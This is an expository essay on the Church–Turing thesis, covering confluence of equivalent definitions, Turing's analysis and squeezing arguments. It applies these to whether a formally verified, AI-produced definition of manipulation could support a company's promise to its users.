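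Rival programmes contradict each other, so most of them are probably wrong. Ross admits this, and also that any given philosopher is likely to be working in a mistaken one. Outsiders are worse off, since they have to choose whom to believe. If five programmes offered incompatible accounts of manipulation, at most one could be right, and an outsider with no way to rank them could give each at most a one in five chance.

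Outsiders can safely take only a conditional result from such a programme. Specialists who share the view that manipulation is trickery can check whether the AI's definition captures trickery, and the company would be reasonable to trust them about that, much as it trusts the Lean kernels about the theorem. But the company's promise to users depends on whether manipulation is trickery, and the programmes disagree about that.

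## Agreement among independent definitions: the Church–Turing thesis

Philosophers seldom agree on their big questions, but logicians and computer scientists have agreed for decades on the Church–Turing thesis, which no experiment or proof checker can settle. It says that the functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules are exactly those that a Turing machine, an idealized computer Alan Turing described in 1936, can compute. The thesis equates an informal notion, which logicians call effective calculability, with a formal one, computability by a Turing machine.

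A common reason for accepting the thesis is that people proposed several very different formalizations in the 1930s and then proved that they all describe the same functions. The logician Robin Gandy called this kind of agreement "confluence".

### Why logicians needed a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method. The method has finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps if followed without error, a person could carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it takes no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four. Mathematicians had recognized such methods since antiquity without defining them, because they could show that a problem had a method by presenting one.

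Showing that a problem has no method is much harder. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") is provable. They expected one to exist. Proving them wrong would require a proof about every possible method, including those nobody had thought of, and therefore an exact definition of "effective method".

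### Primitive recursion and Ackermann's function

By 1931 logicians had a promising class of functions, which we now call primitive recursive. To define a function by primitive recursion, you give its value at 0 and a rule for getting each value from the one before. For addition, the two equations are add(m, 0) = m and add(m, n + 1) = add(m, n) + 1. To work out 2 + 2:

- add(2, 0) = 2
- add(2, 1) = add(2, 0) + 1 = 3
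- add(2, 2) = add(2, 1) + 1 = 4

Multiplication is repeated addition, powers are repeated multiplication, and a great deal of ordinary arithmetic follows in the same way.

Ackermann had already shown that the class was too small. Hilbert used his example in 1926, and Ackermann published the proof in 1928. A later, simpler version of his function has three equations:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
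- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Anyone can follow these rules. For instance, A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2, so A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) = 3. But each increase in m repeats the previous operation, so the values grow very quickly. A(2, n) is 2n + 3, A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so it can't be one of them, although a person with enough paper could still calculate it.

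Adding Ackermann's function to the class would not have fixed the problem, because a more general argument, called diagonalization, also applies to the enlarged class. We can list all the definitions by primitive recursion in a fixed order and call the functions they define f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. To calculate d(7), we find the eighth definition on the list, work out its value at 7 and add 1. So d is effectively calculable, but it isn't on the list because it differs from every fₙ at the input n. The same argument shows that any definition leaves out some effectively calculable function if we can list its functions by a rule and each of them has a value for every input.

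### Church's notation for functions

Alonzo Church taught a course on his own system of logic at Princeton in the autumn of 1931. Much of what we know about the next few years comes from *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981) by Stephen Kleene, a student in the course.

Church's system included a notation for functions, the λ-calculus. In ordinary notation "x + 2" can mean either a number or the function that adds 2. Church's notation for the function is λx.x + 2, and to apply it to 5 we replace x with 5 and get 5 + 2. The notation turned out to be capable of arithmetic even without any number or plus sign in it, because Church could represent a number as the act of applying a function that many times:

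- 1 is λf.λx.f(x)
- 2 is λf.λx.f(f(x))
- 3 is λf.λx.f(f(f(x)))

We can write addition as λm.λn.λf.λx.m(f)(n(f)(x)), which means "apply f to x n times, and then m more times". Adding 2 and 2 takes three steps:

1. Replace m and n with 2, which gives λf.λx.2(f)(2(f)(x)).
2. The inner part, 2(f)(x), becomes f(f(x)), which leaves λf.λx.2(f)(f(f(x))).
3. The remaining 2 applies f twice more, and the result is λf.λx.f(f(f(f(x)))), which is 4.

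A function is λ-definable if some formula produces its values in this way. Every step is a mechanical substitution, so nobody doubted that people could calculate the λ-definable functions. At first, though, nobody at Princeton thought these were the only calculable functions.

Kleene's opinion began to change because of the predecessor function, which subtracts 1 from a number (and leaves 1 as it is, since Church's numbers began at 1). A number in Church's notation applies a function repeatedly, which makes counting up easy and counting down hard. Kleene found the solution early in 1932, in a dentist's office. He kept track of three numbers. In each round, the second number replaces the first, the third replaces the second, and the third then goes up by 1. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the rounds give (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5), so the first number is always the predecessor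 of the number of rounds completed.

When Kleene showed this to Church, Church said that he had just about convinced himself that no formula for the predecessor existed. The result is good evidence because Church had expected the opposite. Kleene then spent months thinking of calculable functions, and he found a formula for every one. Most importantly, given a property that people can check for any number, he could write a formula that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the first number with the property, even if nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

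Kleene and another student, J. Barkley Rosser, also proved that Church's full system of logic was inconsistent, so every statement in it had a proof. This decisive check ended the system, but the λ-calculus survived because it did not depend on the rest of the system.

### Why diagonalization did not work

Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are exactly the λ-definable ones. Kleene tried to refute this by diagonalization, found that he could not, and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

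We can easily list all the λ-formulas in a fixed order, just as we can list the definitions by primitive recursion, but calculations with some λ-formulas never finish. A search for a number that does not exist, for example, goes on forever, so the function has no value at that input. If we define d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 as before, then d has no value wherever fₙ(n) has none, so d can be on the list without contradiction. If d is f₈, say, then any value of d(8) would have to equal itself plus 1, so the calculation of d(8) never ends.

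The argument works only if someone can first remove every formula that fails to finish for some input. No λ-definable method can do this, because otherwise d would be a λ-definable function that differs from every λ-definable function, which is impossible. A critic would therefore need an effective method of sorting formulas that is not λ-definable, and such a method would already refute Church's thesis.

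This persuaded Kleene because diagonalization, the most reliable way of finding a missing function, had failed. It fails against any correct definition, but also against some incorrect ones. Consider the calculable functions whose value is never larger than the input. No rule can list exactly these, because we could use the list to define a new function of the same kind, whose value at n is 0 or 1 and differs from the nth function's value at n. So diagonalization cannot lead out of this class either, even though the class leaves out the calculable function n + 1.

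### Gödel's objection and his own definition

Kurt Gödel, famous for his incompleteness theorems of 1931, came to Princeton in the fall of 1933. In a 1935 letter to Kleene, Church wrote that Gödel had regarded Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had replied by offering to prove that λ-definability covered any definition Gödel proposed that seemed even partially satisfactory.

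In lectures in the spring of 1934, Gödel did offer a definition, based on a suggestion the French logician Jacques Herbrand had sent him in 1931. It lets us define a function by any finite set of equations from which we can derive exactly one value for each input, by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. The equations for addition qualify, and so do Ackermann's. Functions defined this way are now called general recursive. Gödel later wrote that at the time he was "not at all convinced" that they included everything one could define by recursion.

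Church and Kleene proved that the general recursive functions and the λ-definable functions are the same, so Church had met his own challenge. When he published the thesis in 1936, he stated it mainly in terms of recursion, probably because of Gödel's doubts about λ-definability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*. He wrote that the equivalence of two such different definitions, which he considered equally natural, added to the reasons for believing that they were general enough.

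Gödel was not persuaded, even though one of the two definitions was his own. The logician Emil Post objected that Church had presented the thesis as a definition of effective calculability. Post considered it a working hypothesis, and wrote that disguising it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

### Turing's machines

Turing, working in Cambridge, started from what people do when they calculate. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of states. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what it does next. The following machine adds two numbers written as rows of 1s with a blank square between them.

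| State | Symbol on the square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Move right | A |
| A | Blank | Write 1, move right | B |
| B | 1 | Move right | B |
| B | Blank | Move left | C |
| C | 1 | Erase it | Stop |

For 2 + 2, the tape starts with two 1s, a blank and two more 1s, and the machine starts on the leftmost 1 in state A. It moves right to the blank and writes a 1 there, which makes five 1s in a row. It then goes to the end of the row and erases the last 1, leaving four 1s.

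Turing heard about the work at Princeton just as he was about to send off his paper. He added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions, and published the full proof in 1937. Post described nearly the same machine in 1936. Kleene notes that Post did so independently of Turing, but not of the work at Princeton.

In 1936, Church and Turing each concluded that Hilbert and Ackermann's problem is unsolvable. Church had proved that no λ-definable function solves it, and Turing that no Turing machine does. To conclude that no effective method solves it, they also needed the thesis. Hilbert and Ackermann accepted the result and removed their prediction from the 1938 edition of their book, treating a mathematical problem as closed partly because of a conceptual claim. A company would be taking the same kind of step if it based a promise to its users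 on a theorem about "manipulation".

According to Kleene, Gödel accepted the thesis only after he had seen Turing's paper. Gödel later called Turing's analysis "correct … beyond any doubt". He was persuaded mainly by Turing's account of what a person does when calculating, but the equivalence of the different definitions may have helped. The logician Martin Davis told Kleene in 1979 that he thought the two together had convinced Gödel.

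### How one system simulates another

The equivalence proofs show that each system can imitate the others. To imitate a Turing machine with recursive functions, we first represent each moment of its calculation as a number. A list of the machine's state, the head's position and the symbols on the tape fully describes the machine at one moment, and we can encode any such list as a number. For example, the list (3, 1, 2) can become 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and we can recover the list by factoring 600. A complete calculation is a list of these descriptions, so we can encode it as a number too.

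Checking whether a number represents a correct and finished calculation is routine, because each description only has to follow from the one before. A primitive recursive function can do it. To find the machine's answer, we test 0, 1, 2 and so on until we reach a number that passes, and read off the result. In Kleene's notation, every general recursive function φ has the form

φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)).

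Here e is the number of the machine or set of equations, T checks whether y represents a finished calculation for the input x, "μy" means "the least y such that", and U extracts the answer from y. The search for y is the only step that can go on forever.

The proofs that complete the circle are shorter. Kleene had already found λ-formulas for primitive recursion and for search, so the λ-calculus can express the recursive functions. A Turing machine can simulate the λ-calculus because it can substitute one string of symbols into another.

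### The argument from confluence

The argument that these results support the thesis has three premises:

1. Several people proposed exact definitions that could each claim to capture effective calculability.
2. The definitions are equivalent.
3. The definitions would probably not have been equivalent if they had missed the notion.
4. So they probably capture it.

The second premise is a theorem, so it has a decisive check, but it needs careful wording. In *Confusion in the Church-Turing Thesis*, Jay and Vergara (2014) point out that the equivalence holds only for functions on numbers. A programmer who uses the λ-calculus also wants functions whose inputs are λ-formulas. No λ-formula can tell, for every pair of fully simplified formulas, whether the two are the same, while a Turing machine can easily do this by comparing two strings of symbols. Each system can still simulate the other if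 we encode the formulas as numbers, but Jay and Vergara argue that such simulation is weaker than equivalence. This does not affect the original thesis, which concerned numbers.

Most of the uncertainty is in the third premise. Two correct definitions must be equivalent, so if two proposals are equivalent, they are either both right or both wrong in the same way. Suppose that before seeing the proof of equivalence, you thought the two proposals were as likely to be both wrong as both right. If one in ten pairs of wrong definitions were equivalent, the proof would leave odds of 10 to 1 that both proposals are right, or about 91%. If half of such pairs were equivalent, the odds would be only 2 to 1, or 67%.

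### Whether wrong definitions could have agreed

Definitions can agree on the wrong class, as happened with the primitive recursive functions. In 1935 the mathematician Rózsa Péter considered several changes to the rules for primitive recursion. One change lets each value depend on all the earlier values instead of only the last one. She proved that this adds no new functions, and neither does a form of nested recursion. A more restricted version of the rules also gives the same class. Someone who trusted this agreement would have concluded that the primitive recursive functions were all the calculable ones, although Ackermann had already published a counterexample.

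Péter's definitions were variations on a single idea, so they were likely to share its limits. The 1936 definitions have less in common. Kleene distinguished agreement between different formulations from agreement between variants of the same formulation, and gave less weight to the second.

There is also reason to doubt how independent the authors were. Kleene and Rosser were Church's students, Gödel lectured in Princeton, and Post knew about the work there. Turing is the clearest case of an outsider who arrived at an equivalent definition. Gödel's definition also carries some extra weight, because he was trying to replace a proposal he disliked and had no wish to confirm it. Church's λ-calculus began as a notation for functions, not as an attempt to capture calculability, so he could hardly have shaped it to fit the class he hoped to find.

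Later equivalent definitions added less evidence than their number suggests, because the simulation method explains most of their agreement. Hartley Rogers observed in his textbook on computability that if we set reasonable formal conditions on what counts as a computation, we can prove that the resulting functions never go beyond the Turing-computable ones. Any new system that meets these conditions and can imitate a Turing machine will therefore produce the same functions, so the tenth such system adds hardly any evidence. It remains uncertain whether some effective method takes steps that do not meet the conditions, and more systems of the same kind cannot settle that.

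This is why some authors value the argument from confluence less than Turing's analysis, which concerns the steps themselves. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) calls arguments like Turing's "vastly superior". It makes the comparison because of the similar Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which says that the problems we can feasibly solve are those a computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the input's length. According to the paper, the only evidence the literature offers for that thesis is that different models of computation can simulate each other.

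The Church–Turing thesis also had an advantage that few conceptual claims have. One half of it is nearly beyond dispute, because a person can follow the instructions in a Turing machine's table. So the definition could be wrong only by leaving something out, and critics have known for decades that they would need to find a function that people can calculate and a Turing machine can't. Some logicians still doubted that the search for such a function could ever be complete. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) quotes László Kalmár, who thought that effective calculability must remain an informal notion because what it covers will keep changing as mathematics develops.

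Logicians have tried to go beyond the class of computable functions by giving the machine more resources. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw and colleagues showed that if a Turing machine that can toss coins computes a particular sequence with positive probability, an ordinary Turing machine can compute it too. If the chance of success is better than half, the ordinary machine can work through the possible coin tosses and take the answer that more than half of them give.

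### What confluence is used for

The philosopher Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, argues that mathematicians appeal to equivalent definitions for several different purposes, and that most of these do not require the definitions to match an informal notion. He describes three practical ones:

- **Guessing what will be true.** Church was confident that he could cover any definition Gödel proposed, and Post expected his own to be equivalent to general recursion before anyone had proved it.
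- **Saving formal work.** Authors of textbooks describe a procedure in words and take it for granted that a Turing machine can do it. Experience with many translations between systems justifies this, and Chen finds the same practice in theories of infinitely long computations, where there was no informal notion to capture.
- **Ruling out tricks of encoding.** If a result holds however we represent the objects, it does not depend on one peculiar representation.

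The way a problem is encoded can make it much easier. A Hamiltonian path in a network visits every point exactly once, and finding one is famously hard. But if we agree to list each network's points in the order of such a path whenever there is one, finding it becomes easy, because whoever wrote the list has already solved the problem.

In 1993, for example, Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined quantum Turing machines without restricting the numbers that govern their transitions. Leonard Adleman and colleagues then showed that such machines could quickly solve problems of every degree of unsolvability. This was possible because the digits of a single number can contain the answers to infinitely many unsolvable problems, and the definition allowed such numbers in the machine. In the 1997 journal version of their paper, Bernstein and Vazirani required the numbers to be efficiently computable.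 The disagreement between definitions was more useful here than agreement would have been, because it exposed a mistake.

Chen leaves the more philosophical purposes to a second paper, but his dissertation, *Confluence and Classification* (2024), contains an earlier treatment of them. There he distinguishes evidence that a definition is correct from evidence that it is worth studying and evidence that it resists counterexamples. Kleene wrote in 1952 that agreement among very different notions strongly indicates that the class they define is "fundamental", but a class can be fundamental without being the one people had in mind.

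Chen compares the situation with the debate over whether atoms exist. By 1860 chemists had several methods of calculating atomic weights that gave similar results, but many scientists still doubted that atoms existed. Early in the twentieth century Jean Perrin obtained matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from very different phenomena. He also confirmed Albert Einstein's predictions about the irregular motion of tiny grains in a liquid. The philosopher Penelope Maddy credits this second kind of evidence with settling the debate. On Chen's account, Turing's analysis showed what the agreeing definitions had all been about, as Perrin's experiments had done for the agreeing measurements.

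### Three definitions of randomness

Mathematicians have also found a striking confluence in the theory of random sequences, where the case for a thesis is much weaker. Consider an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A sequence that alternates 0101… forever does not seem random, while one that comes from fair coin tosses almost certainly does. There are three well-known ways of making the difference exact:

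- **Statistical tests.** A random sequence passes every test for unusual patterns that a computer could carry out, such as whether about half its digits are 1s. Per Martin-Löf proposed this definition in 1965.
- **Incompressibility.** No computer program much shorter than the opening stretch of the sequence can print that stretch, however long a stretch we choose.
- **Betting.** Nobody who bets on the digits one at a time, using a strategy of a suitable computable kind, can win an unlimited amount of money.

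The exact versions of the three definitions pick out the same sequences. The definitions come from statistics, information theory and gambling, so their agreement is at least as surprising as the agreement in 1936. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi concluded in their textbook that the definition captures the intuitive idea of randomness, and in 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed this as a thesis, modelled on the Church–Turing thesis.

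Christopher Porter, whose 2021 paper Chen discusses, rejects the thesis because there are rival groups of equivalent definitions. For example, Turing machines cannot solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding which computer programs eventually stop. If we strengthen the tests, programs and betting strategies by letting them use the answers to this problem, the three resulting definitions are again equivalent, but they pick out a smaller set of sequences.

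For example, if someone types a computer program by tossing coins, the binary digits of the probability that the program eventually stops form a sequence that meets all three of the original definitions of randomness. Someone who had the answers to the halting problem could predict every digit, so the sequence fails the stronger definitions. Our ordinary idea of randomness does not seem to settle whether the sequence is random, and Porter concludes that randomness is not a single idea that any one definition could capture.

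He therefore holds that equivalence supports a claim of correctness only if there is a single group of equivalent definitions. For calculability, the standard group has no serious rival. The primitive recursive functions form a second group, but Ackermann's function rules that group out, because it is not primitive recursive and everyone agrees that a person could calculate it. Nobody has found a sequence that similarly rules out a rival definition of randomness. Chen emphasizes that the weaker definition is still very useful to mathematicians.

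### Confluence for a definition of manipulation

The AI's definition counts an influence as manipulation only if it works by planting a false belief. For the company to have an argument from confluence, other people would have to propose definitions that start from different ideas, such as the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Someone would then have to prove that all the definitions are equivalent, and Lean could check the proof.

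The two definitions are probably not equivalent. A seller who lies about a car's mileage gives the buyer a false belief, but the buyer may reason perfectly well from it. The first definition counts the lie as manipulation, and the second arguably doesn't. Trying to prove them equivalent would still be useful, because it would produce a specific case on which they differ, as the quantum computing example did, and the company could ask people what they think of it.

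If the proof succeeded, the company would have to ask who had written the definitions, and when. An AI could rephrase one definition in ten equivalent ways in a minute, so ten versions from the same system would be about as much evidence as one. It would be better if several teams committed to definitions before they saw each other's. It is harder to say whether a second AI system would count as a separate team. The teams would also have to avoid sharing a mistake through the mathematics they use. If all of them used a formal model of people that includes beliefs but not moods, none of their definitions could count sulking as manipulation, and they would agree about sulking only because of the model.

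The company would then have to look for rival groups of definitions, as Porter did for randomness. Under one group, only deception might count as manipulation, while under another, emotional pressure would count too. Each could be precise, natural and supported by its own equivalence proofs. If the company promised that a system would not manipulate users, they would not know which group it meant, and many would presumably expect the promise to rule out emotional pressure such as sulking.

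## Deriving a definition from premises about the informal notion

The logician Georg Kreisel asked about confluence, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" In *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) quote him and agree that confluence is weak evidence.

Another kind of argument starts from a few simple claims about the informal notion that competent people will find hard to deny. Its author then proves that whatever satisfies those claims also satisfies the formal definition. People still have to judge the claims, but mathematicians or a computer can check the proof. Turing's 1936 paper contains the best-known example.

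### A person calculating on paper

When Turing wrote about a "computer", he meant a person working with pencil and paper. He asked what such a person can do while working out a number, and answered by describing the limits on a single step. Each limit corresponds to a feature of his machine.

| Premise about the person | Reason | Feature of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| They can work on a strip of paper divided into squares | The second dimension of a page is convenient but not essential | A tape |
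| They use finitely many symbols | If there were infinitely many, some would look almost identical | A finite alphabet |
| They have finitely many relevant states of mind | If there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart | Finitely many states |
| They take in a limited number of squares at once | Nobody can tell at a glance whether a number has fifteen 9s or sixteen | A head that reads a limited number of squares |
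| In one step they change at most one symbol, on a square they are looking at | We can break any larger change into steps like this | A head that writes one symbol at a time |
| In one step their attention moves a limited distance | They must recognize the new squares immediately | A head that moves a limited distance |
| What they see and their state of mind determine what they do next | Someone following fixed rules has nothing else to go on | A table of instructions |

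Turing explained why some of these limits are less restrictive than they look. A person who needs more symbols can combine the ones they have, as we do when we write numbers with ten digits, and one who needs more states of mind can write more on the paper instead.

The limit on attention also allows for jumping to a distant, labelled place in a text, because the search for the label can be broken into small steps that a machine can carry out too. Turing's example is a mathematical paper so long that it contains a Theorem 157767733443477. A reader looking for that theorem would have to compare the numbers digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil.

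Turing then described a machine with one internal state for each of the person's states of mind and a head that reads as many squares as the person can see. An ordinary Turing machine reads only one square at a time, but it can imitate this machine by visiting the squares in turn and using its state to remember what it has read. With 12 symbols and 5 squares, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 possible views, so the imitation needs many states, but only finitely many. A Turing machine can therefore compute anything that a person with these limits can calculate.

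The premise about states of mind is the hardest to assess, since nobody knows how to count them. Turing gave a second version of the argument that doesn't need it. He imagined someone who does one step at a time, leaving a note that explains how to continue before going away. The note and the symbols on the tape then contain everything needed for the next step. A machine can work with the notes because they are also symbols.

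### Why the analysis was more convincing than equivalence

Church had also tried to argue from the individual steps of a calculation. He assumed that each step was recursive and concluded that the whole calculation was. Boker and Dershowitz report that the main objection to this argument is that it is circular, because someone who doubts that every calculation is recursive may also doubt that every step is. Turing avoided the problem by starting from premises about symbols, squares and attention.

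Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, explains the difference similarly. Turing's predecessors had studied how to compute a function's values inside a formal calculus, while Turing looked directly at the person calculating and their cognitive limits. In his 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church wrote that Turing's definition had the advantage of making its match with the ordinary notion "evident immediately". The logician Yiannis Moschovakis calls Turing's arguments pivotal in the quick acceptance of the thesis.

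Turing's analysis had convinced Gödel, who also valued the agreement among definitions. Chen quotes Gödel's 1946 remark that Turing's concept was important largely because it did not depend on the formalism chosen. But Gödel was explaining why the concept mattered, not arguing that it was correct.

Gödel later criticized one of Turing's premises. He wrote that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of states of mind a person can distinguish might grow without limit as they work. Kleene replied that one mathematician must be able to explain an algorithm completely to another, in a finite conversation, before either uses it. Nobody could do that for a procedure that depends on states of mind they have not yet developed.

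Kleene's reply seems right to me, at least for the notion that logicians were trying to define. Because Turing had stated the premise separately, Gödel could say exactly what he doubted, and Kleene could respond to that. Gödel would have found it harder to be so exact if he had only been asked whether Turing machines capture calculation.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

In the 1960s Kreisel gave an argument of this kind for another notion, logical validity. He used "informal rigour" to mean analysing informal notions as precisely as possible and drawing conclusions from their evident properties. Dean and Kurokawa note in *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) that he compared it to "philosophical proof".

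An argument is valid in virtue of its form if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever things there are and whatever its names and descriptive words mean. The argument "Everyone loves someone, so there is someone whom everyone loves" is not valid in this sense. Suppose the people are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "loves" means "is less than". Then the premise is true, because every number is less than some number, but the conclusion is false, because there is no number that every number is less than. An interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false is called a countermodel.

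Logicians had two exact notions that might replace the informal one. They could ask whether an argument has a proof in a standard formal system, or whether it has a countermodel built from sets. Kreisel's argument, for arguments that we can write in first-order logic, goes as follows:

1. If an argument has a formal proof, it is valid. The system has only a few rules, and we can see that none of them leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Chaining the rules together is therefore safe too.
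2. If an argument is valid, it has no set-theoretic countermodel, because a countermodel is a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
3. If an argument has no set-theoretic countermodel, it has a formal proof. This is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929.
4. So the valid arguments are exactly the ones with formal proofs, and exactly the ones without countermodels.

Steps 1 and 2 are informal because they mention validity, which nobody has yet defined exactly. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, calls them philosophical premises. Step 3 uses only exact notions and is a theorem. The argument is convincing because steps 1 and 2 are much easier to accept than the conclusion.

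The conclusion is also not obvious. The objects in a set-theoretic model have to form a set, and the collection of all sets is too large to be one, so an argument might have no set-theoretic countermodel and still fail when we use it to talk about all sets. Kreisel rules this out, because any argument with no set-theoretic countermodel has a formal proof, and we can trust formal proofs whatever we are talking about.

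The completeness theorem in step 3 has assumptions of its own. Eastaugh explains that it is equivalent, over a weak basic theory, to weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite tree made of sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. A computer program can describe some of these trees even though no program can trace an infinite path through them. Most mathematicians accept both the lemma and the theorem, but someone who believed only in computable objects would have to reject both.

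### What a squeezing argument needs

Dean and Kurokawa describe the general pattern. We need a narrow condition that clearly suffices for the informal notion to apply, a wide condition that everything falling under the notion clearly meets, and a theorem that the two conditions pick out the same things. The informal notion lies between them, so it must pick out those things too.

The theorem is usually missing. The logician Peter Smith (2010) gives the example of tall men in *Squeezing arguments*. A man over seven feet is certainly tall, and a tall man is certainly over five feet, but these conditions don't settle whether a man between five and seven feet is tall.

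Smith also argues that Kreisel's argument does not start from our everyday idea of one claim following from another. Everyday usage does not settle whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether "The cup contains some water" implies "The cup contains some H₂O molecules". Under Kreisel's notion of validity, everything does follow from a contradiction, but the inference about water is invalid because "water" and "H₂O" are not logical words and we may reinterpret them.

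So someone has sharpened the notion before the squeezing begins, and people could have sharpened it differently. Some logicians, for example, think that the premises of a valid argument must be relevant to its conclusion. Smith criticizes the philosopher Hartry Field for presenting Kreisel's result as a result about the intuitive notion. Kreisel showed instead that a partly sharpened notion, which still looks vague, already determines exactly which arguments are valid.

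Calculability needs similar preparation. The everyday phrase "can be computed" leaves open who is computing and whether they have to finish in a reasonable time. Smith thinks a squeezing argument is possible once we settle on step-by-step calculation with no practical limits.

### Axioms for calculation

Computability by a Turing machine is an easy narrow condition for calculability, since a person can follow the machine's table. The wide condition must hold for every calculation, and logicians have tried to state it as a set of exact axioms. If they can prove that whatever satisfies the axioms computes only what a Turing machine can, they have a squeezing argument for the Church–Turing thesis.

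Robin Gandy, Turing's student, published such a set of axioms in 1980, but for machines instead of people. He assumed that atoms have a minimum size and that signals have a maximum speed. Each part of a machine can then respond only to a limited neighbourhood in one step, though any number of parts can work at the same time. Szabó mentions the example of the Game of Life, in which all the cells of a grid change together according to the states of their neighbours. Gandy proved that machines meeting his conditions can compute only what Turing machines can.

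Boker and Dershowitz list several objections to his conditions, including that they leave out analogue devices and that quantum physics violates the condition on neighbourhoods. The philosopher and logician Saul Kripke argued more generally that the digits of a physical constant, such as the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, might form a sequence that no Turing machine can compute. If so, a device with unlimited time and energy that measured more and more digits would do something no Turing machine can. That would refute a claim about physical machines, but not the claim about a person following rules.

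Wilfried Sieg returned to computation by a person and reduced Turing's premises to two ideas. Boundedness means that a person can immediately recognize only a limited number of symbol configurations. Locality means that they can change only configurations they immediately recognize. Sieg turned these ideas into exact axioms and proved that anything satisfying them is Turing computable. He also produced a version for Gandy's machines that relaxes two of Gandy's four conditions.

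Dershowitz and Gurevich object that both Gandy and Sieg require us to describe each stage of a calculation as a particular kind of set, much as Turing required a string of symbols. Real algorithms work on lists, graphs, tables and many other things. We can translate these into strings or sets, but then we have to assume that the translation is itself something a person could calculate. They propose four postulates that avoid this:

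- **Sequential time.** An algorithm proceeds in separate steps, and its current state determines the next one.
- **Abstract state.** A state consists of some objects and some operations on them, and the list of operations is fixed and finite. It makes no difference what the objects are, so long as they are related in the same way.
- **Bounded exploration.** There is a fixed, finite list of expressions whose values determine what the algorithm does next. If two states give these expressions the same values, the algorithm makes the same changes in both.
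- **Computable start.** At the beginning, the only operations available are undeniably computable ones.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. At each step we replace the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder when we divide a by b, and we stop when the second number is 0. Starting with 48 and 18, we get (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. However large the numbers are, each step depends only on a, b, r and whether b is 0.

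By contrast, an instruction to check whether any earlier entry in a table equals the current one breaks the rule of bounded exploration if we count it as a single step, because the number of entries we have to look at grows with the table. We can still do the check as a series of steps.

Gurevich had already proved that a very simple kind of program can imitate, step by step, any algorithm that satisfies the first three postulates. The program is a finite list of commands of the form "if these values are equal, change this value to that one". But these postulates also allow algorithms that work with exact lengths, including irrational ones, as Euclid's method can. They even allow an algorithm to begin with an operation that solves the halting problem in one step. The fourth postulate, which requires a computable start, excludes such cases. Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that a Turing machine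 can compute any function computed by an algorithm that satisfies all four.

### Kripke's route through logic

Kripke took a different approach, treating calculation as a kind of deduction. When we calculated 2 + 2 from the two equations for addition, we were deducing "add(2, 2) = 4" from them. His main premise, which the logician Martin Davis named Hilbert's thesis, is that we can express the steps of any mathematical argument in first-order logic. The rest of the argument is short:

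1. We write the instructions for a calculation as first-order premises. The result of the calculation follows from them.
2. By the completeness theorem, there is a formal proof of whatever follows from first-order premises.
3. A Turing machine can go through all the formal proofs from those premises, one after another, until it finds one that ends with a value for the function.
4. So a Turing machine can compute the function.

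The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that this is circular. If the Church–Turing thesis were false, there might be a stronger logic whose proofs people could check mechanically but no Turing machine could. Hilbert's thesis rules this out without an argument. Kripke would not regard a procedure as a computation if we could not express its steps in first-order logic. This is defensible, but it shows that someone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis can also doubt Hilbert's.

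### Whether axioms only move the question

A common complaint about all these results is that proving something about an informal notion requires assuming something about it, so we have replaced the question of whether Turing machines capture calculation with the question of whether the axioms do. Boker and Dershowitz report the criticism that this just "moves the goalpost", and Szabó concludes that no mathematical proof can decide the thesis. Turing himself said that all arguments for his claim were bound to be appeals to intuition.

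The requirement of a computable start is a good example of the complaint, because "undeniably computable" contains the notion that the postulates are supposed to explain. Boker and Dershowitz say that the 2008 version is somewhat circular, because it uses recursive functions to decide which operations an algorithm may start with. Their own fourth postulate, proposed in 2005, does not use recursive functions, and they later showed that the two versions give the same result.

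Defenders reply that every proof starts from something unproved. The logician Elliott Mendelson added that mathematicians accept the definition of a function as a set of ordered pairs, although the notion of a set is no clearer than that of a function. He considered it unreasonable to demand more of a definition of calculability. Joseph Shoenfield thought it might be possible to write down axioms about computable functions that most people would find evidently true, and to prove the thesis from them.

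Stating the axioms is useful, even though the critics are right that proving a theorem does not justify its axioms. It is easier to judge whether a person can recognize unlimited amounts of text at a glance than whether Turing machines can compute every calculable function. People who disagree can also find out which axiom they disagree about.

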